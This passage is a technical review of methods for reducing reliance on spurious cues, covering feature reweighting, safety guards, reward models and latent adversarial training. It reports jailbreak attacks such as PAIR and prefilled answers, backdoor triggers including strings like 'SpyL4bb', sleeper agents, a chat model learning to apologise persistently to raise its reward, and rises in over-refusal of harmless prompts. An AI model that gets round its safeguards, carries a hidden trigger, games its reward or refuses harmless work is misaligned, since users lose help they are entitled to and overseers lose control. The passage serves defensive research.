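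In safety training, though, the groups could resemble JTT's error set. If the reward penalised over-refusal, harmless prompts with alarming words would be among the prompts the model often fails. The extra weight would still have no effect on a prompt the model refuses every time, because it multiplies GRPO's advantages, which would all be zero.

Panaganti and colleagues' second method may be more useful here because it changes how many responses the model samples for each prompt. One answer among the refusals is enough to produce a training signal. If a model answers a harmless prompt only 10% of the time, four samples have a 34% chance of including an answer, and sixteen have an 81% chance.

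#### Vulnerability-aware alignment

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) come closest to JTT's two stages in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. They fine-tune a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, then check which of the original safety prompts now get harmful responses. Any prompt that gets a harmful response at least once during this process goes into a vulnerable group, and the rest form a second group. Finally, they repeat the safety training with a form of group DRO that also trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights.

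The model had learned these examples before the harmful fine-tuning, so the method targets forgetting. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced the share of harmful responses after a later round of harmful fine-tuning from 34.5% to 24.8%, averaged over four tasks, with no loss of task accuracy. On one task, sentiment classification, the share was 32.9% with ordinary safety training, 26.4% with the weight changes but no groups, and 20.0% with both. The grouping contributed about half of the improvement.

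Three other results are relevant to JTT. Randomly swapping 10% of the examples between the groups raised the share of harmful responses only from 20.0% to 21.1%, so the method tolerates some errors in the grouping. Training only on the vulnerable group left 29.3% of responses harmful, much worse than adjusting the balance between the groups during training. Groups that Chen and colleagues found with Llama 2 also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that a smaller or older model could sometimes identify the examples to emphasise.

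The experiments don't show whether the vulnerable prompts are counterexamples to any cue. A model that refuses because of an alarming word might first forget prompts that lack it, and comparing the words in the vulnerable prompts with those in the others would be a simple test. Chen and colleagues measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not over-refusal, so the gain in safety may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

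## Reweighting the last layer

Just Train Twice retrains the whole network, which is unnecessary if the network already represents the intended feature but gives it too little weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces only the trained network's last layer, using a small set of examples in which the cue doesn't predict the label. On the usual benchmarks it does about as well as group DRO with a fraction of the compute. The method suits safety guards and reward models, which can end in a small scoring layer, but works much less well for chat models because their last layer produces every token.

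### The procedure

DFR has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze it, run it on a held-out set with group labels, and record the activations h that enter the last layer. Rescale each activation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Build a balanced subset by keeping every example in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
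4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the balanced subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

With two classes, the new layer is a logistic regression that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the network in the image experiments has 2,048 final activations, often more than the number of balanced examples. Its strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose λ using half of the held-out data, then refitted the layer on all of the held-out data.

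### A two-feature example

Suppose a network has only two final activations, a cue c and an intended feature f, each +1 or −1. Both labels are equally common. The cue matches the label in 95% of the training examples, and the intended feature matches it in 90% of the examples in every group. After standard training, the last layer computes

$$z = 3c + 0.5f$$

For a counterexample with label +1, the cue is −1. Even if the intended feature is +1, the logit is −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the network gives the wrong answer. It misclassifies every counterexample but no other examples.

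When the two activations make independent errors, logistic regression without a penalty gives each one the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the share of examples on which it matches the label. In a group-balanced set, the cue matches the label half the time, so its weight is log 1 = 0. The intended feature gets log 9 = 2.2. The counterexample's logit is now +2.2, and accuracy is 90% in every group. The worst group has gained 90 points, while the larger groups have lost ten because the model no longer uses a cue that was right for them.

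Refitting on new data with the original mix of groups would still misclassify the counterexample. The intended feature's weight would more than quadruple, to 2.2, but the cue's weight would be log 19 = 2.9, leaving the counterexample's logit at −0.7. The gain on counterexamples therefore comes from balancing the groups.

### Benchmark results

The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' results. The group DRO figures come from earlier work.

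| Benchmark | Standard: average / worst group | DFR: average / worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 69.9% |

The balanced subsets contain only 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA, because the smallest held-out groups have 133 and 182 images. Building the subsets requires labelling more images than they contain, because someone has to find the rare examples first. Only 182 of the 19,867 images in CelebA's held-out set show blond men.

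DFR also trains on held-out data that most competing methods use only for tuning. This helps particularly on Waterbirds, where the held-out set already shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refitted the last layer on that set without further balancing and reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group.

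The last layer should be retrained on examples the network has not already trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images for this step, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the network had memorised its training counterexamples, so their activations separated the classes in ways that don't carry over to new images. The new layer could then fit those examples without using the intended feature.

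Retraining more of the network on the balanced set lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it was 88.3% with a new last layer, 83.0% after retraining the last block of layers, and 77.8% after training the whole network from scratch. On Waterbirds, training from scratch reached only 35.6%. A few hundred images are far too few for learning new features, though they are enough for weighting existing ones.

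### What the frozen activations contain

A new last layer can only help if a weighted sum of the activations separates the classes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying how often colour matched the label during training:

| Colour matches the label | Standard: worst group | New last layer: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
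| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. Even when a model trained the standard way got every example in its worst group wrong, its activations still held most of the information about digit shape. With a perfect correlation, however, the new layer fell 17 points short of what the network could have learned.

The shortfall is greater when the intended feature is much harder to learn than the cue. One set of composite images showed a 0 or a 1 in the upper half and a car or a truck in the lower half, and the vehicle determined the label. When the digit predicted every training label, the refitted network did about as well as one trained on the digits alone, which scored 61.4% after the same refit. The network had learned almost nothing about vehicles beyond what a digit classifier would have learned. When the correlation between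 digit and label was 95% or 99%, the same procedure recovered the vehicle feature almost as well as a network trained on vehicles without digits.

Pretraining supplies many of these features. An ImageNet-pretrained network reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when only a new last layer was trained on bird photographs. So a high Waterbirds score doesn't show that a network learned bird features from standard training on biased data, because it may have learned them during pretraining. On CelebA, the same ImageNet network reached 73.1%, and training it on faces added 15 points.

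Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely on an object's shape instead of its surface texture. They refitted its last layer on images whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. On images where shape and texture disagreed, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. Both approaches reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, from 76.0% to 65.1% after refitting the last layer and to 60.3% after full training.

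### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR needs group labels for the examples it trains on. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace those labels with the network's own mistakes. They train the network on 80% of the training data until it converges, then use the other 20% to retrain the last layer. Example i in that 20% gets the weight

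$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

Here p̂ is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and β is one divided by the number of examples with that label. γ controls how much more weight goes to examples with low p̂. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.05 gets about 63 times the weight of one with the same label and p̂ = 0.99. Because p̂ lies between 0 and 1, no example can get more than e^4.4, or about 81, times the weight of another with the same label.

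The last layer then minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert_2^2$$

where φ is the new last layer and φ̂ the old one. The penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that it doesn't fit only the hardest examples.

Automatic feature reweighting identifies mistakes on examples held out from the first model's training, so it doesn't need to stop that training early, as Just Train Twice does. On average, it adds about 6% to standard training time, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the two groups of counterexamples make up 5% of the training images, but with γ = 4.4 every group received between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

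| Benchmark | Standard | Just Train Twice | Automatic reweighting | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 52.3% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. In the X-ray task, the network must detect pneumonia, and the cue is which of two collections an image comes from. Worst-group accuracy improved on this task, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

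The formula fails to balance the groups in CelebA. Blond women are the second-worst group and outnumber blond men by about 16 to one, so much of the extra weight for mistakes goes to them. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to give each group equal weight, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%. They also trained a neural network to find the best possible weighting from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. This suggests that the predictions and class labels don't contain enough information to balance the groups, which would also limit other ways of reweighting by mistakes.

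The method still needs group labels to choose γ and λ, but very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled images were enough for nearly the full gain. DFR overfitted the same five images and so did worse than standard training. On CelebA, DFR overtook automatic reweighting as the number of labelled examples grew.

### Choosing retraining data by error or disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues studied how much the choice of retraining data matters. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks a small number of held-out examples and adjusts the existing last layer on them. One version picks the examples with the highest loss. Another compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and picks the examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. This second version needs no labels to pick examples, so only the selected ones have to be labelled, sometimes as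 few as 20. Tuning still requires a small set with group labels.

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set, unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Whole held-out set, labels balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Small random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest-loss examples | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
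| Disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

These CivilComments figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because LaBonte and colleagues merged the eight identities into one cue, leaving four groups instead of 16.

Selecting examples on which the early copy and the finished network disagreed was the most reliable method that didn't need group labels. Selecting the highest-loss examples worked poorly on CivilComments, where the network's worst-group accuracy fell during training. The early copy was therefore less biased than the finished network, the reverse of what Just Train Twice assumes. Disagreement can find useful examples whichever copy relies more on the cue. Some high-loss examples were also too hard for a last layer to fit. On MultiNLI, accuracy on the selected examples was as low as 0% even after training on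 them.

The benefit of selecting by disagreement looks smaller when random selection is the baseline. On CelebA, the random selections scored 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so the 3.7-point lead for disagreement is uncertain. Much of the improvement over the unbalanced set comes from balancing the labels, which all the small selections do.

Even a slightly better mix of groups can help. LaBonte and colleagues started from balanced sets and replaced examples from the worst group with others of the same class. On CelebA, this changed the set from 92 images in each group to 23 of blond men and 161 of blond women. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples preserved 67% of the gain, averaged over the four benchmarks.

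They also found that training on 95% of the data and refitting the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced labels in both stages, improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over training on everything at once. They called this a "free lunch". The gain was puzzling because both parts of the data had the same shortage of counterexamples.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for an explanation of why the method works. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples don't collapse this way, so the new layer might have learned more about the features from them. But the researchers found no sign of collapse within the usual number of training passes on the four benchmarks.

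Group balance explained the results much better. Refitting the last layer gave large gains when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues conclude that automatic feature reweighting and label balancing both work mainly by bringing the groups closer to equal size. Neither method can do this for a group with no examples, and WildGuardMix has no harmful responses that include a refusal.

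### Is the last layer enough?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

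| Group | Standard | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues treat the gain of 21 points on malignant lesions without a patch as a success for DFR, but class balancing explains it better than reduced reliance on the patch. The standard network was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so the patch can't explain most of its errors on those without one. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, and balancing the classes makes the network more likely to call a lesion malignant. This also fits the loss of 17 points on benign lesions without a patch. The 98.6% accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch should be read with caution too, because the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from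 real ones.

Some neurons in the last hidden layer responded mainly to the lesion, and others to patches or the edges of the image. DFR gave many of the latter a weight of zero, but it also kept some mixed neurons, which responded to the patch if there was one and to the lesion otherwise.

A weighted sum can separate some mixtures. If one neuron outputs f + c and another outputs c, subtracting the second from the first recovers f. But if a mixed neuron stops carrying information about the lesion when a patch is present, no choice of weights can recover that information from it, and the classifier depends on other neurons for it.

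This is evidence that DFR can leave a shortcut partly in place, but it doesn't show how often. Le and colleagues give a few examples of the mixed neurons and warn that the activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets. Keeping a mixed neuron also doesn't prove that the final decision depends on the patch, since other neurons may cancel its effect. A more direct test would be to add patches to images and count how many decisions change, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal phrases.

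### Using activations from earlier layers

The last hidden layer may also have lost information that earlier layers contain. Training gives a network little incentive to preserve a feature through to the last layer if the cue already predicts the label. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one when test data differ from training data. Classifiers built on earlier layers often matched last-layer retraining even when only the last-layer method had access to data from the new distribution.

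*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) extends DFR to all layers while keeping the network frozen. The method joins the activations from every layer and fits a linear classifier to them on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all of a feature's weights towards zero together. It then trains a new classifier on only the features with the largest weights.

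| Benchmark | DFR | All-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

The gain on CelebA is well outside the variation between runs, but the gain on HAM10000 is not, and the method did worse on Waterbirds. Most of the selected features came from the later layers, so early layers added little in these experiments. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data, more of the features came from early layers, which they attribute to strong cues there. Adding layers gives the classifier more cues as well as more intended features to choose from, so balanced data become more important.

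These results are consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that retraining more layers does harm. Retraining more layers changes the features using only a few hundred examples, while the all-layer version keeps the features fixed and changes which of them the classifier can use.

### The last layer of a chat model

LaBonte and colleagues suggest that retraining the last layer could be especially useful for large language models, because retraining the whole model is expensive. Their language experiments used BERT as a classifier, whose last layer had two or three outputs. A text generator with 4,096 final activations and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 410 million weights in its last layer, too many for a few hundred balanced prompts to determine.

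Changing the weights for a single token would still have side effects. If a developer made "I" less likely because it often opens refusals, the model would also use it less in stories and letters.

A developer could instead leave the output layer unchanged and train a linear probe, a separate yes-or-no classifier with only 4,097 parameters, on the model's activations for group-balanced prompts. The probe could block a harmful request that lacks the usual alarming words. But if the model refuses a harmless request, the probe can only flag the error, and the developer needs another way to produce an answer.

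For such a classifier, the token position matters as well as the layer. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the end of the user's instruction would be a better place to detect mistaken refusals than the last token of the chat template, where the model produces its first word. Although that last token is the obvious equivalent of a bird classifier's final activations, its activations appear to mostly reflect the refusal itself.

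### Safety guards

A guard that ends in a classification layer can use DFR without changes. A guard that writes its verdict as a token needs a small adjustment. If its two possible verdict tokens have output weights w₁ and w₂, the difference between their logits is

$$z = (w_1-w_2)\cdot h$$

plus a constant if the layer has one. The developer can record h at the point where the guard gives its verdict and fit a new weight vector in place of w₁ − w₂. The guard's output layer stays as it was, so its ability to write other text doesn't change.

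For the refusal shortcut, the four groups are harmful and unharmful responses, with and without a refusal. GR-Train's 114 harmful responses with a refusal would allow a balanced set of 456 responses, slightly smaller than the one for Waterbirds. The developer should set these responses aside before training the guard, since reusing training examples lowered the score on CelebA by nearly eight points. WildGuardMix lacks one of the groups, so someone would first have to write or generate it. If all the new examples came from one source, the refitted layer might learn their style, much as the skin classifier might have learned to spot pasted patches.

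A new last layer helps only if the verdict position still carries information about the harmful text. An inserted refusal might stop the attention layers from passing that information to that position. A developer can check by fitting the new layer and testing it on harmful responses with unfamiliar refusal phrases. If it fails where a classifier on an earlier layer succeeds, the network has lost the information between the two layers. In guards that write out their reasoning first, the activations at the verdict also reflect the conclusion just written. Refitting the last layer would not correct faulty reasoning in that text.

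### Reward models

A reward model usually has a language model as its base and a single linear layer, the scoring head, that turns the final token's activations into a score. With h⁺ and h⁻ as the activations for the preferred and the rejected response, the usual loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(w\cdot(h^+-h^-)\right)$$

This is a logistic regression on the difference between the two sets of activations, so DFR can refit it directly. In the balanced set, the cue should appear in the better response as often as in the worse one.

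Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a case where this could matter. Their reward model had learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. During reinforcement learning, the chat model began to apologise persistently to raise its reward, and training collapsed. A balanced set for this cue would include many pairs in which the response with an apology is worse.

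Huang and colleagues freeze the reward model's base, citing Kirichenko and colleagues as a reason. Their method, R2M, adds an attention module that takes the chat model's activations as input, and it updates both this module and the scoring head throughout reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that updates only the head. The table gives win rates when the chat model trains with GRPO, and the rates for the dialogue tasks are adjusted for length.

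| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Head updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Head and attention module updated | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating only the head helped a little in dialogue and did harm in summarisation. This is weak evidence against DFR, which depends on outside labels that contradict the cue, because Huang and colleagues derived their labels from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scored response as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected. If the model wrongly rewards apologies, these pairs label the apology as the better response, and further training strengthens the shortcut.

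A direct test would freeze the reward model's base and fit two new heads to the same number of human-labelled pairs, one set with the original mix and the other balanced for apologies. If the balanced head scored unnecessary apologies lower and ranked other responses equally well, the head trained on the original mix was overweighting the cue. The researchers would then need to train a chat model against each head, because reinforcement learning may find other cues that the balanced set did not cover.

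## Latent adversarial training

At each step of latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change to the model's hidden activations that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. The trainer must know what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't need a prompt that causes it, so the method can work against cues that nobody has identified. It has made language models harder to jailbreak and removed most of the effect of triggers planted in them. But one later comparison found far more over-refusal after this training, so part of the gain may come from models refusing more readily.

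### The two nested optimisations

Ordinary adversarial training searches for changes to the input that cause errors, such as small changes to an image's pixels, and trains the model on the altered inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, change the hidden activations instead. They split the model into a first part f, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns those into an output. Training then solves

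$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. The inner step finds the change that most increases the loss on the correct response y. It moves δ repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks it whenever it exceeds the limit. The outer step updates the weights with that change in place. The finished model runs without any changes to its activations.

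This form is untargeted because any error will do. A language model's loss on a refusal rises if it gives harmful instructions, but also if it produces gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for several kinds of harmful behaviour. It searches for the change that makes a chosen bad response ỹ most likely:

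$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The outer step trains the model to give the good response y even with δ* applied. For a harmful request, ỹ is a compliant answer and y is a refusal.

Casper and colleagues use changes to activations as a substitute for inputs that the developer has not thought of. They don't assume that an attacker can edit activations. If an unknown prompt causes harm by shifting the activations in a certain way, the inner step may find a similar shift without finding the prompt. It may also find shifts that no real prompt can produce, and the model then learns to resist those too.

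### What the attack does to a shortcut

The earlier two-feature example shows how this could reduce reliance on a cue. Its last layer computes z = 3c + 0.5f, where c is the cue and f is the intended feature. On a training example where c, f and the label are all +1, the training signal is only 0.03, so the layer's weights barely change.

Now let the inner step move the pair (c, f) by a distance of up to 1.2. In a linear layer with weights w, the worst change lowers the margin by ε times the length of w:

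$$m_{\text{worst}} = w\cdot h-\epsilon\lVert w\rVert = 3.5-1.2\times 3.04=-0.15$$

The training signal rises to 0.54, and the outer step moves the weights in the direction

$$h-\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}=(-0.18,\;0.80)$$

The attack mostly perturbs the shortcut cue because the layer relies on it most. Training against the attack lowers the cue's weight and raises the intended feature's weight, even though the data contain no counterexample to the shortcut.

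The attack doesn't favour the intended feature beyond that point. If every training example looks like this one, the weights move towards equality. A counterexample with c = −1 and f = +1 would then get a logit of zero, which is better than the original −2.5 but favours neither class.

The outcome also depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. If the intended feature's activation were 0.1 instead of 1, and the limit were small enough for the layer to withstand the attack, the cue would end up with ten times the intended feature's weight. It would then contribute 100 times as much to the margin, the same ratio as under spectral decoupling. A deep network could also learn to increase the cue's activation, which would make a change of fixed size matter less.

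### Choosing layers, limits and protective data

Casper and colleagues attacked a single layer. After trying several, they chose the fourth of 32 hidden layers in Llama 2 7B and the third of 24 in a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on perturbation size. For jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

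Researchers have to find the best value of the distance limit ε by trial and error. A distance of 1 may be large for one activation and trivial for another, and Casper and colleagues say that ε is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. Rescaling the activations before measuring the distance made no clear difference.

In the targeted form, the attack changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens. The inner step scores a harmful answer and the outer step scores a refusal. These responses have different tokens, so a change fitted to one would not carry over to the other.

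Training only on attacked harmful prompts could damage everything else the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a second loss on ordinary conversations, with no attack in place. In one version, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In the other, a penalty keeps its predictions close to those of a frozen copy:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\big]$$

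The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty generally preserved capabilities better in the experiments. It would also preserve any over-refusal already in the frozen copy, unless the developer left the prompts that the copy wrongly refuses out of the ordinary data.

These choices make the method hard to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the dataset, layers and limit all strongly influenced the results, and that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning was important for stable training. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

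### Jailbreak results

Sheshadri and colleagues used separate language models to generate harmful requests, compliant answers and refusals. Their baseline, refusal training, makes the refusal more likely and the compliant answer less likely. They then added attacks on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and on four hidden layers. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Released model | Refusal training | Embedding and latent attacks added |
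|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated prompt rewriting (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first five rows show how often attacks succeeded. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, succeeded in 14.3% of cases after refusal training and 3.3% with the added attacks. The drop is smaller when measured from the released model, because refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. The Llama 3 comparison has no version with embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent attacks contributed. The MMLU score fell by 2.6 points.

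In an extra experiment, training against untargeted attacks harmed general performance less than training against targeted ones. It gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most jailbreaks, but much weaker protection against those that used optimised text or supplied the opening of the model's response.

With Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for adversarial text throughout training, needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues could still break the Llama 3 version by hand, getting it to answer a harmful question by presenting the question as history schoolwork.

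The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. Sheshadri and colleagues scored PAIR at 8.9% on the released Llama 3 model with one automated grader and 54.0% with another. On inspection, they also estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their main grader had counted as successful had failed.

Two other groups tested the PAIR attack on Llama 3 8B. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) compared several defences on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests.

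| PAIR success rate | Released model | Refusal training | Targeted latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% |
| Yi and colleagues, HarmBench | 62.4% | 40.3% | 11.3% |
| Yi and colleagues, AdvBench | 78.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% |

The improvement appears every time, but its size varies widely. Against another attack, which adapts a prompt template to the model, targeted latent training lowered the success rate from 91.8% to 12.9% on HarmBench requests but only from 76% to 67% on AdvBench requests. Untargeted training did worse than plain refusal training on AdvBench, with an average attack success rate of 28.4% compared with 24.1%.

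### Over-refusal

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on jailbreak tests, so these tests can't show whether a model judges intent better. The same three studies also measured refusals of harmless prompts, with very different results.

| Share of harmless prompts refused | Released model | Refusal training | Targeted latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues: prompts styled like the harmful ones | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
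| Yu and colleagues: XSTest | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Yi and colleagues: OR-Bench | 10.0% | 18.6% | 44.6% |

XSTest and OR-Bench both consist of harmless prompts that look risky. On the 130 OR-Bench prompts that Yi and colleagues used, refusals rose from 13 to 58. They used a language model as the judge and counted indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, which would miss refusals worded differently. Yi and colleagues may also have trained their own version of the model with different settings. Finding out why the results differ would require testing one model on all three prompt sets with the same judge.

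The OR-Bench result is the most worrying because the problem did not show up in Yi and colleagues' capability tests. MMLU accuracy fell only from 62.6% for the released model to 62.2% after targeted latent training.

Yi and colleagues also compared where prompts lie in activation space before and after training with their own variant, which removes selected refusal-related activations from harmful prompts. Before training, harmless prompts that look alarming lay close to other harmless prompts. After training, they lay between harmless and harmful ones. A model that had learned to rely more on harmfulness should have kept them on the harmless side.

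To undo some of this shift, Yi and colleagues fit a linear classifier at each layer that separates alarming but harmless prompts from ordinary harmless ones. When the finished model receives an alarming-looking prompt, they move its activations towards those of ordinary harmless prompts. In Llama 3, this cut over-refusal from 52.3% to 36.2%, although the paper's main comparison gives 26.2% for what appears to be the same model. In Mistral-7B, over-refusal fell from 83.1% to 45.0%, but attack success rose from 10.7% to 26.4%.

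The correction's classifiers train on two kinds of harmless prompt and no harmful ones, so they may mistake a harmful prompt for a harmless one that only sounds alarming, and move it to the harmless side. This could explain why attack success rose for Mistral-7B. In Llama 3, however, attack success fell from 67.9% to 13.8% with the correction, and nothing in the method explains why.

### Hidden triggers as planted cues

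A backdoor is a planted cue that changes a model's behaviour whenever it appears in the input. For example, someone might train a chatbot to answer harmful requests that contain a particular word. The model may still recognise harm and refuse such requests without the word, so the cue overrides the intended feature. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't write counterexamples for it, so backdoors are the closest available test of latent adversarial training against a dominant cue.

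Ordinary safety training can leave such a cue in place. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the experiment, adversarial training often failed to remove this backdoor and could even strengthen it.

Sheshadri and colleagues used five models, each with its own hidden trigger, from a competition to find such triggers. They trained the models with DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful responses, without the triggers. In a second version, they also attacked four hidden layers to make the model prefer the harmful response, then trained it to prefer the harmless one. A reward model scored the safety of the finished models' responses.

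| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | DPO with latent attacks, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The prompts contained the trigger in every column except the last. With the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO left the score at −12.71, and Sheshadri and colleagues say it made the backdoor stronger. When they trained on approximate reconstructions of that trigger, the score was −12.74 with DPO alone and 2.43 with DPO and latent attacks.

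Training with latent attacks therefore removed most of each trigger's effect and usually lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. After this training, the four triggers in the table still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Some of that drop might come from putting any odd string into a prompt, and testing a control string that was never a trigger would show how much.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. Their results on five keyword triggers are encouraging, but they didn't test the method on the sleeper-agent model itself, and they knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

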